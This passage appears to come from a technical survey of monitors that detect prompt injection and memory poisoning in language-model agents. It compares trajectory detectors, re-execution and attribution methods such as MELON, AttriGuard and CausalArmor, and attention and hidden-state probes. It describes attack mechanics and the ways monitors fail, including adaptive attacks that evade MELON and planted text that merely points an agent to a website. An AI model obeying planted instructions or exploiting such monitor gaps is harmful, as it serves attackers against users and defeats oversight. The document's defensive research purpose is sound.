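The simplest method is to turn each step into an embedding, average the embeddings, and check whether the average is unusual. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that this works poorly. If one step in ten is wrong, the average moves only a tenth as far as that step's embedding, and ordinary differences between tasks can easily hide the shift. An isolation forest reached an F1 of 0.53, and the best of three standard methods reached 0.69. DriftNet also averages its steps, but only after the Transformer has compared them with one another.

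Trajectory Guard instead reads the steps in order with a recurrent network, which compresses them into 128 numbers. A second network reduces the user's task to 128 numbers as well. During training, the detector learns to place each task close to its own sequence of steps and far from the sequences for other tasks. For each pair of sequences, the penalty is

max(0, d(task, own steps) − d(task, other steps) + 1)

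where d is the distance between the two sets of numbers. If a task lies 0.4 from its own steps and 0.9 from another run's steps, the penalty is 0.5. If the other steps lie 2.0 away, it is zero. The network also learns to reconstruct the sequence of steps, which it should do less well when the order makes no sense. With both parts of the training, F1 on validation data was 0.92, compared with 0.82 and 0.75 for either part alone.

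Unlike DriftNet, Trajectory Guard compares the steps with the user's task. It covers only the planned actions, not the results the tools return, so it can't directly detect an instruction planted in those results.

Advani tested Trajectory Guard mainly on errors that GPT-5 inserted into normal runs, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a request about a phone contract. These were ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.88 on one set of runs and 0.94 on another. Advani also used errors that GPT-5 had made in the same way to choose the alarm threshold.

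In two further tests on outside data, Trajectory Guard flagged 86 percent of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and 92 percent of 184 runs from Who&When, a collection of ordinary failures in systems with several agents. Neither set contained clean runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. The unfamiliar format of the logs may also partly explain the results. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell with length, from 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten.

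*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts explicit rules from logs of normal tool calls. In one example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments first looks up the symptoms, then analyses the patient's description, and then contacts one or more departments. TraceAegis learns that the first two steps must come in this order, but that the agent can contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. It also learns conditions on the content, such as which symptoms lead to which department.

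A new run has to pass both checks. If the agent contacts a department before it looks up the symptoms, the order is wrong. If it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order is normal but the content makes no sense.

TraceAegis reached F1 scores of 0.93 for a healthcare agent and 0.96 for a purchasing agent, on a mixture of illogical sequences and runs with malicious tool results. It also detected attacks that testers at a technology company staged against an agent. These agents follow fairly fixed procedures, which suits the method. A general assistant may receive a different request each time, in which case few rules about the order of its tool calls would hold.

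The method also depends on training logs that are free of attacks. As TraceAegis processes more runs, it can add new relationships between tools but never removes old ones. If the training logs included an undetected attack, TraceAegis would probably keep accepting that attack's sequence of calls.

TrajAD, another detector from 2026, focuses on finding the faulty step. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, its dataset contains 63,484 runs, made by altering correct runs at a known point. Human reviewers agreed with the marked location in 94.5 percent of cases. The faults are ordinary mistakes, and the detector identifies a single step. In a hijacked run, however, the malicious instruction enters at one step and the damage occurs at others, and an operator needs to know both.

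| Detector | Main training data | Tests on attacks | Tests on ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | Labelled artificial runs | Artificial injections | None |
| Trajectory Guard | Normal runs | RAS-Eval, without clean runs | GPT-5's inserted errors; Who&When |
| TraceAegis | Normal logs | Malicious tool results; staged attacks | Illogical sequences |
| TrajAD | Altered correct runs | None | Inserted mistakes |

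Attacks can look quite different from ordinary errors. An inserted error often makes no sense for the task, but a good injection gives the agent a plausible reason for its next action, so the sequence of tool calls may remain coherent while serving the attacker.

### Auditing afterwards and blocking in time

A monitor can audit a run after it finishes, but to block an action it must intervene before the action takes effect. The banking example shows what information a monitor has, and what it can still prevent, at each point.

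| When the monitor checks | What the log shows | What the monitor can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| After the fee lookup | A suspicious instruction has arrived | The new beneficiary and any transfer |
| When the agent requests the new beneficiary | The agent is about to act on the instruction | The new beneficiary and any transfer |
| After the run | The bank has added the beneficiary | Later transfers |

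Right after the fee lookup, nobody can know whether the agent will obey the injected instruction. DriftNet's labels depend on this, because an instruction counts as an injection point if the agent obeys it and as a failed injection if the agent refuses. The best time to intervene is after the agent requests the new beneficiary but before the bank receives the request. The step has no result yet at that point, but DriftNet's training examples all include one. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest that the network could score a log as it grows, but they tested only complete logs.

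*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs when it must decide before the run ends. The attacks are similar to those of Pulipaka and colleagues, but here the document plants a false rule in the agent's memory about where to send certain emails. When the user asks for such an email in a later session, the agent looks up the rule and sends the message to the attacker.

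In Leong's setup, the agent can list the names of its stored facts but must call a separate tool to read their contents. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, the agent must make this call before it can send the email. A successful attack therefore leaves a recall followed by a send in the log. A single rule based on this sequence separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.956 across 2,520 attacked sessions with nine models.

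Leong also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 19 features of the tool calls, such as their number and order. With the whole session available, its AUROC was 0.990, meaning that it ranked the failed attack as more suspicious in about one in a hundred random pairs of a successful and a failed attack. When Leong cut each log just before the first email went out, leaving only 13 of the features, the AUROC fell to 0.934, or an error in about one in fifteen pairs.

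The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because cutting the log removes steps from every successful attack but from only 240 of the 601 failed ones. The direction of the change is still easy to explain, because the second most important feature in the full version was the number of emails sent. That number is useful evidence for an audit, but the attacker may already have the data by the time the monitor can record it.

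An audit can still limit the damage by identifying the false memory, so that the operator can delete it before the next session, and by revealing other users who received the same document. Its false alarms take up some of a reviewer's time, whereas a blocking monitor's false alarms interrupt the user's work. A blocking monitor must also be fast. Trajectory Guard needs about 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, compared with more than half a second for the language models that Advani called over the internet as judges.

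### Why the memory signature is not a usable detector

Neither of Leong's figures shows that the detector would work in practice. The comparison sessions were all failed attacks, and none were ordinary clean sessions. The 2,520 sessions also produce only 22 different combinations of the 19 features, and a table of the usual outcome for each combination achieves the same 0.990 as the random forest. When Leong kept all sessions with the same model and defence on the same side of the split, so that no near-copies of the test sessions appeared in training, the AUROC was 0.907. The 0.934 comes from the same kind of random split as the 0.990, so it is probably too high as well.

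A more serious problem is that the signature, a recall followed by a send, is also common in benign sessions. An assistant produces it whenever it looks up a colleague's address in its memory and then sends an email. Across 4,160 sessions with 13 models, Leong found the signature in 24.7 to 57.6 percent of benign sessions, depending on the test conditions. Leong recommended it as a first filter in an earlier version of the study, but has since withdrawn that recommendation and rejects the signature as a detector on its own.

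The signature does not show that the agent obeyed the false rule. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced it in all 20 of their attacked sessions but never emailed the attacker.

Checking the recipient can still produce many false positives. When Leong tested a rule that flags every outside recipient, it flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the company. Requiring both an outside recipient and the recall sequence still flagged 45 percent. DriftNet uses similar contact information, but only about 10 percent of clean runs in AgentDrift include an outside recipient, so its low false-positive rate might not hold for an assistant that often writes to customers.

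A log can also omit the event a detector needs. In many assistants, the surrounding software selects relevant memory entries and inserts them into the model's input, so the assistant doesn't call a tool to read them. Leong compared the two designs using GPT-4.1. When the agent had to call a memory tool, the trained classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks. When the software inserted the memory, it flagged none of 57. Developers can configure the software to log these retrievals, but the same event would then appear in the logs of many ordinary sessions.

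## Testing what caused an action: re-execution and attribution

A log records an agent's steps but not what caused them, which is why Leong's memory signature also appeared in failed attacks. A monitor can test for the cause by holding back a proposed tool call, changing part of the agent's input, running the model again, and checking whether it proposes the same call.

### Running the agent without the user's task

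*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the planted text. Removing the user's request should therefore change an ordinary action but leave a hijacked one much the same.

When the agent proposes a tool call, MELON queries the same language model a second time. This masked run receives everything the tools have returned so far, joined into one text, but not the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. MELON replaces the request with a neutral prompt to summarise the text, first following any instructions in it. Harmless text should lead to a summary and no tool call, while a planted instruction should lead to the call the attacker wants.

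MELON then writes each tool call as a short text and converts it to an embedding φ. It compares a call c from the original run with a call h from a masked run by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

similarity = φ(c) · φ(h) / ( |φ(c)| · |φ(h)| )

Identical calls have a similarity of 1. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the run before the tool receives the call. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, and for payments, only the recipient and amount, because two runs rarely word a message the same way.

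The two runs may also reach the attacker's task at different times, since only the original run has other work to do. MELON therefore caches every call from the masked runs and compares each new call with all of them. In the following invented run, the user asks the assistant to summarise today's email and add any meetings to the calendar. One email contains a planted instruction to send $500 to account X.

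| Step | Original run proposes | Masked run proposes | Cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox | Nothing | Empty | The search goes ahead |
| 2 | Add a meeting to the calendar | Send $500 to X | Send $500 to X | No match, the entry goes ahead |
| 3 | Send $500 to X | Nothing new | Send $500 to X | Match, the run stops |

Without the cache, MELON would have missed the payment at step 3. If the agent had ignored the instruction, no call would have matched and the user would have received the summary. A simpler monitor that raised an alarm at any call in the masked run would have stopped the agent even then.

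Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on a version of AgentDojo with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Each attack case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The next table gives results with and without MELON, averaged over four wordings of the planted instruction.

| Agent's model | Attack success | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 69.1% → 58.8% |
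| o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 57.7% → 50.5% | 46.5% → 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% | 54.7% → 46.3% |

The second query roughly doubles the cost of using the model, although the two queries can run at the same time. Comparing only the tool calls was essential. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's whole response, including its written text, attack success with GPT-4o rose from 1 to 17 percent on the most effective of the four attacks, which is disguised as an important message from the user.

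Of 66 examined attacks that got past MELON, 48 needed no tool call, for example because the attacker's goal was to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. In another ten, the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted, while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls did not match.

For a version that averages the similarity over n different neutral prompts, Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on false alarms. If the average similarity for a clean action is μ and the threshold θ is higher, the probability of a false alarm is at most

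exp( −2n (θ − μ)² )

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, this limit is about 0.0003. The limit does not apply when μ is above the threshold θ, which happens if a harmless text leads the model to make the same call under almost any neutral prompt. In that case, adding prompts makes a false alarm more likely.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill ends by asking for a transfer to a given account. The masked run follows the bill's request and the original run proposes the same transfer, so MELON stops the payment the user asked for. With GPT-4o, MELON flagged nine of the 97 clean tasks.

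### Weakening the observations

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's experiment by keeping the user's request and weakening the retrieved text. If a call reappears, this suggests that the user's request was enough to produce it, so AttriGuard treats the call as acceptable. In MELON's test, a call that reappears is suspicious.

The quantity of interest is what He and colleagues call the control effect of the observations on a call c:

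control effect = ln p(c | original text) − ln p(c | weakened text)

If the agent makes a payment with probability 0.9 after reading the original email and 0.01 after reading the weakened one, the control effect is ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. If the second probability is 0.8, the effect is only 0.12. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard runs the model once on the weakened text and checks whether it still makes the call.

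A second language model weakens the text at one of three levels. The first level turns data structures into plain sentences. The second, which is the default, also turns commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. The third also weakens any stated reasons for acting. The rewriting is meant to keep amounts, names and account numbers. For GPT-4.1 mini, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time at the first level and never at the other two. The same model completed 76 percent of clean tasks at the first level, 71 percent at the second and 68 percent at the third.

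AttriGuard repeats the test at each step with the agent's real earlier actions in place, so differences between the two runs cannot accumulate. A call fails if the second run does not use the same tool, and passes if the tool and arguments match exactly. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. After a failure, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and can continue with the task.

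In the example above, the weakened email states that $500 should go to X. The user asked only for a summary and calendar entries, so the agent has little reason to pay in the second run, and AttriGuard blocks the transfer. If the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, the weakened bill would still contain the amount and account number, so the second run should still include the payment and AttriGuard should allow it.

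He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. None of the four fixed attacks succeeded on AgentDojo with any of these models. With Llama, the share of clean tasks completed fell from 60 to 54 percent and the average running time rose from 14 to 41 seconds. The losses were concentrated in travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls and so give the two runs many chances to differ.

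The researchers excluded 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases because either the attacker needed no tool or the user had handed the decision over entirely, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker could edit. The perfect score therefore does not cover the cases that provide the least evidence for this kind of test.

An attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases succeeded against AttriGuard in 7 percent of cases with Gemini and 10 percent with Llama, compared with 82 percent against MELON with Gemini. Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the agent visit a certain website. The planted text only had to mention that the site had more information. AttriGuard had nothing to weaken in such a plain statement, and the agent treated the visit as part of its research.

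### Measuring each text's influence

Both of these monitors run a full second query at every step. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) runs its test only before privileged actions, which are those with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending, writing or paying. It treats each tool result as one span of text and deletes the spans one at a time. The influence of a span X on a proposed call Y is

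influence of X = [ ln P(Y | all text) − ln P(Y | all text except X) ] / length of Y

CausalArmor measures length in tokens, the word pieces that language models process. It calculates the influence of the user's request the same way and flags any span with more influence than the request. It gets the probabilities in a single batch from a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, instead of the agent's own model.

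The invented figures below illustrate this for three payments. With all the text present, the log probability averages −0.1 per token.

| Situation | Without the request | Without the email | Influence of the request | Influence of the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies the account number | −1.4 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Email contains a planted instruction to pay | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
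| User asks the agent to pay the bill in the email | −0.5 | −1.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

CausalArmor would flag the email in the last two cases. The email has a large influence in the third case because the model cannot guess the account number without it.

After a flag, another language model removes instructions from the flagged text while trying to keep the facts, and the agent chooses its action again. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, since the agent may already have accepted the attacker's claims. Without this deletion, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3 to 1.8 percent. A false alarm therefore causes some delay, but the payment can still go ahead.

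Deleting one span at a time can miss an instruction that an attacker has planted in two emails. Deleting either copy leaves the other in place, so both may appear to have little influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several texts, but argue that this is hard in practice because some passage usually has to trigger the action.

### Judging the influential text against rules

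*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence without changing the input, using attention weights, which reflect how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token. It takes these weights from Llama 3.1 8B and selects the three passages, each about 210 tokens long, that receive the most attention. A second model, Qwen3 4B, receives these passages with the user's task, the agent's action and a list of rules, and decides whether the passages contain an injection.

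The rules for agents with tools include exceptions for legitimate work. An instruction does not count as an injection if it leads to an action the task requires, or if it comes from a source the user named. The second exception could let an attack through. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice and an attacker has taken over her account, a judge following the rule would treat the attacker's instructions as harmless.

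With GPT-4o as the agent's model, AgentWatcher reduced attack success on AgentDojo from about 31 percent to 1 percent or less, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 73 to 70 percent. But finding the influential passages contributed almost nothing to this result. In a comparison using a single agent model, Wang and colleagues gave the judge the full text instead, and it did equally well against attacks. The agent completed 70 percent of clean tasks with the full text and 71 percent with selected passages. Selecting passages helped more on some collections of long documents. In one set of coding tasks, it lowered the success rate of a simple attack from 10 to 3 percent.

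Researchers have tested all four monitors with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. The table gives AgentDojo results with and without each monitor, under the attack that poses as an important message from the user.

| Monitor | Tested by | Attack success | Clean tasks completed | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Kim and colleagues | 32.5% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 49.5% | 2.2 times the running time |
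| MELON | He and colleagues | 33.0% → 0.2% | 57.6% → 54.4% | 1.4 times |
| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | 33.0% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 times |
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.3 times |
| AgentWatcher | Wang and colleagues | 46% → 1% | 62% → 58% | 8.2 seconds per check |

He et al. measured running time on attacked runs, while Kim et al. measured it on clean runs. With fewer than 100 clean tasks, a difference of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

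The benefit is smaller for models that already resist these attacks. Without a monitor, the same attack succeeded only 2 percent of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet and 5 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. CausalArmor brought both figures close to zero, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 89 to 82 percent for Claude and from 93 to 87 percent for Gemini. With MELON, Claude completed 74 percent of them.

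### When legitimate work depends on retrieved text

A user who asks an assistant to pay the invoice in an email has authorised the payment, but the amount and account number have to come from the email. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Influence Is Not Authority* that what shaped an action and what the user authorised are separate questions. A test of influence can show that the email shaped the payment, but not whether the user authorised it.

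The researchers built 24 matched cases covering payments, emails, calendar invitations and new members of a chat workspace. In one version of a payment case, the user gives Alice's account number, while in the other the agent gets the same number from a legitimate tool. The user's permission and the resulting transfer are the same in both. They scored both versions with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's test because its code was not available.

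The payment looked more like an attack when the account number came from the tool instead of the user. The score shifted this way in all 24 cases, whether Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B supplied the probabilities, by an average of 1.18 and 1.01 points respectively. An unauthorised version, in which the money went to someone else, looked worse than the authorised payment that used the tool, but only by 0.53 and 0.46 points. The score therefore partly reflects authorisation, but the source of the account number affected it about twice as much.

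The table shows how often each monitor flagged or blocked the two kinds of action. In the rows marked "conflicting", the retrieved text also contained an instruction that contradicted the user's.

| Monitor | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor's test, using Llama | 63% | 75% |
| CausalArmor's test, using Gemma | 73% | 92% |
| AgentWatcher, text agrees with the user | 17% | 88% |
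| AgentWatcher, conflicting text | 100% | 100% |
| AttriGuard, conflicting text | 47% | 36% |

No threshold allowed CausalArmor's test to fully separate authorised from unauthorised actions. At a threshold that flagged no authorised actions, the test caught only 25 percent of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 38 percent with Gemma.

AgentWatcher did much better when the text agreed with the user. Its result on conflicting text is partly due to its instructions, which require the judge to report an injection even if the agent has ignored it. The text did contain an injection, but if an alarm stops the run, anyone who can plant text can prevent the agent from doing its job. In a separate test on 200 attacked inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16 percent to zero but also lowered task completion from 60 to 28 percent.

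AttriGuard's figures are more surprising. It accepts a call without further review when the run on weakened text proposes exactly the same call. This happened for 138 of 240 unauthorised calls but only 70 of 240 authorised ones. The sample is too small to show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones.

These percentages are not estimates of how often the monitors would interfere with ordinary work, because Ahad and colleagues designed the cases to isolate one difference and supplied the unauthorised actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. AttriGuard looked better when they let agents carry out 14 tasks from start to finish. With conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24 percent of runs without AttriGuard and 3 percent with it. The authorised outcome occurred in 54 percent of runs without AttriGuard and 67 percent with it,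 a difference that may be due to chance.

The same runs show why wrongful blocks matter. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases. After it blocked an authorised action, the agent never recovered in nine cases. The tested version also had a fault that let 18 of 168 privileged calls skip the check after a block.

### Replies to the objection

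Zhu and colleagues argue that MELON's nine false alarms are real risks, because in each case the user told the agent to follow instructions that nobody had verified. This is partly convincing, since an attacker could have edited the bill. But MELON would flag the genuine bill too, so the alarm shows only that the payment depends on the bill, which the user already knew.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the more a user lets retrieved text decide, the less an attacker has to override, and that attribution cannot check whether the text is authentic. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful calls instead of blocking them. That would work well for an occasional payment, but a user who has to confirm every action that relies on an email may stop reading the requests.

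CausalArmor cleans the text and tries again, which makes false alarms less disruptive. In the reconstruction by Ahad and colleagues, 18 of 26 harmless privileged decisions triggered the cleaning step, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. The agent can still complete the task if the cleaning preserves the facts it needs.

Ahad and colleagues recommend a separate check of what the user authorised. One system, CaMeL, goes further and plans the agent's actions without exposing the planner to retrieved text. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the four attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed 38 percent of clean tasks, compared with 58 percent without a defence, and took about 14 times as long. A narrower check may slow the agent less and let it complete more tasks. For a payment, the software could compare the account number with a record of approved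 suppliers, though someone would have to maintain that record.

### Dependence compared with rarity

Attribution is probably the most useful kind of importance pattern for language-model agents. The drone detectors of Hickling and colleagues needed thousands of labelled examples to learn which patterns of importance were typical of attacks. MELON and AttriGuard need none, because they test directly whether an action depends on the retrieved text. They can accept an unusual request that came from the user and catch an ordinary-looking payment made only because of a planted instruction.

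This advantage applies mainly when the attacker makes the agent do something the user did not ask for. It probably would not help with the bill on which an attacker has changed only the account number. MELON would probably block both the genuine payment and the fraudulent one. AttriGuard would probably allow both, because the user asked for a payment and the weakened text keeps the account number. CausalArmor might flag both bills, but its cleaning step would probably leave the account number in place, so the agent would then pay the attacker.

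Running the model again cannot fix this, because the second run uses the same text as the first. The monitor still needs a trusted record of the supplier's account number.

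## Reading attention and hidden states

MELON and AttriGuard run a language model a second time to find out what an action depends on. Reading attention and hidden states takes less compute because the model already produces them while processing its input. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which companies have for models they host themselves but usually not for models they use over the internet.

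A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights for the earlier tokens. Each layer also produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether the input contains an injection. Vyas and colleagues used similar internal signals to find backdoor triggers in control policies.

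### Attention that shifts to the planted text

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that when an input contains a planted instruction, some attention heads attend less to the original instruction and more to the planted one. The shift was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

To find these heads, they told the model to say a certain word and added 30 random sentences, one at a time, as data. They made an attacked version of each by appending an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head, they measured how much attention the last token of the input gave to the original instruction, and selected the head if

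(μ_clean − kσ_clean) − (μ_attacked + kσ_attacked) > 0

Here μ is the average attention, σ is its standard deviation, and k is 4. If a head's attention averages 0.60 on clean inputs and 0.10 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both, the difference is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so the head qualifies. If both standard deviations are 0.08, the difference is 0.28 − 0.42 = −0.14, so the head does not qualify.

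The focus score is the selected heads' average attention to the instruction, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is too low. On two collections of single prompts, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models tested. In Llama 3 8B, only about 0.3 percent of heads were selected, and using every head instead lowered the AUROC on one collection from 0.986 to 0.821.

### The same heads in an agent

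Hung and colleagues reported that heads chosen on these simple sentences also work on other data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this claim on agents, using the same five models, and proposed a classifier, AttnDA, that uses every head. The table gives average AUROCs when the training data are simple synthetic sentences and when they are examples from the same collection as the test data.

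| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, matching training | AttnDA, matching training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The original heads were almost useless on AgentDojo. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped in the model that Kawasaki and Lee plotted. They attribute the failure to AgentDojo's long, structured tool results.

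Attention Tracker's selection rule is also too narrow for agents, because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls under attack. In Qwen2 1.5B, 42 percent of heads shifted the other way on AgentDojo. AttnDA can use both kinds of head. Apart from a small correction for stability, it gives each head the weight

w = (μ_attacked − μ_clean) / (σ²_attacked + σ²_clean)

and adds up the weighted focus scores. The weight is positive for a head whose attention to the instruction rises under attack, and heads with inconsistent attention count for less.

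AttnDA needs training examples that resemble the agent's real inputs. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other three collections in the table, its AUROC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. The 0.94 is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.00, because they had just 51 AgentDojo samples and used some of them for training.

Neither method needs a second run of the model, but storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. Kawasaki and Lee expect that storing only the last token's weights would reduce this.

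### Probes that predict exposure

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on AgentDojo runs. Before each agent turn, a probe classifies the hidden state at the point where the reply will begin. They label the turn "exposed" if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent then obeys it.

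The training data covered eight combinations of application, attack wording and system prompt. The hardest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. On this test, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly optimistic because Dong and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same test data, but the probes clearly transferred to new applications and wordings. With Qwen3 8B, 256 training examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909.

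When Qwen3 8B processed the text of other models' runs, its probe detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe did. A company could therefore use a small open model to monitor a closed one. But the result also suggests that the probe mainly detects something in the text, which may not show how the agent's own model will react.

### What the probes have learned

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a weakness in this kind of test. The clean examples come from the same runs as the attacked ones, but from steps before or after the injection. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable steps and make tool results longer, so a probe can score well by recognising the step or the length.

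To show this, they trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. The classifier didn't use the language model, yet its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three controls at the same step of the same task: a clean twin without the injection, a look-alike with the attack's formatting but a harmless notice, and a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Against clean twins, the standard probe's median AUROC was 0.87 in familiar applications, down from 0.99 in the usual test. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell further, to between 0.65 and 0.75, so the probe detects something about the injection itself.

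They also trained a new probe whose negative examples included clean twins and look-alikes, which they call matched negatives. The table shows the share of inputs that each probe flagged at the default threshold of 0.5 (median across six models).

| Input | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched negatives, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched negatives, new applications |
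|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its usual formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Matched negatives removed most of the false alarms, but they also made the probe miss many more of the plainly worded attacks in new applications. The threshold matters too. When it allowed alarms on 1 percent of a new application's normal tool results, the standard probe caught 87 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe with matched negatives caught 74 percent. Most of those attacks scored high enough that a strict threshold caught them while excluding most clean twins.

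It is also unclear how much the hidden states contribute on AgentDojo's attacks. When both had matched negatives, a simple classifier that counts words in the tool result distinguished attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe. The probe was better at catching plainly worded attacks, and its threshold worked better on new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, it caught 82 percent of successful attacks in new applications, while the word-counting classifier caught 38 percent.

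Dong and colleagues anticipated the concern about shortcuts. As they added training data, the gap between the probe's scores on the training data and on new settings narrowed, which they took as a sign that it relied less on shortcuts. This argument works for shortcuts that exist only in the training data, such as a particular attack phrase. But if injections arrive at similar steps in the training and test data, a probe that relies on the step number will do well on both.

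*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) therefore tests probes for prompt attacks on datasets entirely absent from training. Dong and colleagues also did this, and their probe, trained on AgentDojo, reached an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixture of two other agent benchmarks. This is stronger evidence, although those benchmarks may share some of AgentDojo's regularities.

### Controls for a web agent

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined probes for an agent that uses websites. They planted instructions in three places, and the probes' AUROC was 0.998 for a banner on the screenshot, 0.705 for the page's underlying text, and 0.771 for a tool result.

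For the two text attacks, a classifier scored 1.000 using only four numbers: the step, the length of the run, the length of the input, and how much longer the input was than the clean version of the same step. The last number guarantees a perfect score because it is zero for every clean input and positive for every attacked one. A monitor in use would have no clean version to compare with. The score therefore reveals a flaw in the test, but it does not show that the probe used length.

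Comparing the attack with harmless added text of roughly the same length is more informative. In this comparison, the AUROCs fell to 0.355 and 0.362, so the probes usually scored the harmless text higher than the attack.

The researchers changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour. They then used the original probe to compare each new banner with a clean page and with the malicious banner.

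| Replacement banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the malicious banner against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious banner from gibberish, so its score of 0.998 mostly reflects the presence of a banner with text. It was somewhat better at distinguishing the malicious banner from harmless instructions, so it may respond partly to meaning. The test is small, with one model, 20 test runs and five harmless instructions. The confidence interval for the scrambled banner runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

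Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Readable Before Actionable*. They wrote prompts in which the same command is either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarise, and the command appears with or without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they trained probes to distinguish the two roles, then reversed the link between quotation marks and role, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probes still reached AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.918 on two models, while a classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and formatting scored 0.508.

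Hidden states can therefore represent whether text is an instruction or data, independently of its format. But the task was easier than detecting a real injection, because the user's message stated whether to execute the command or summarise it.

### Probes trained on ordinary errors

A defender without examples of attacks might train a probe to recognise incorrect tool calls in normal runs, hoping it will also flag a hijacked agent's wrong actions. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested this with three models on AgentDojo. They counted a tool call as incorrect if it did not match the benchmark's correct call, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

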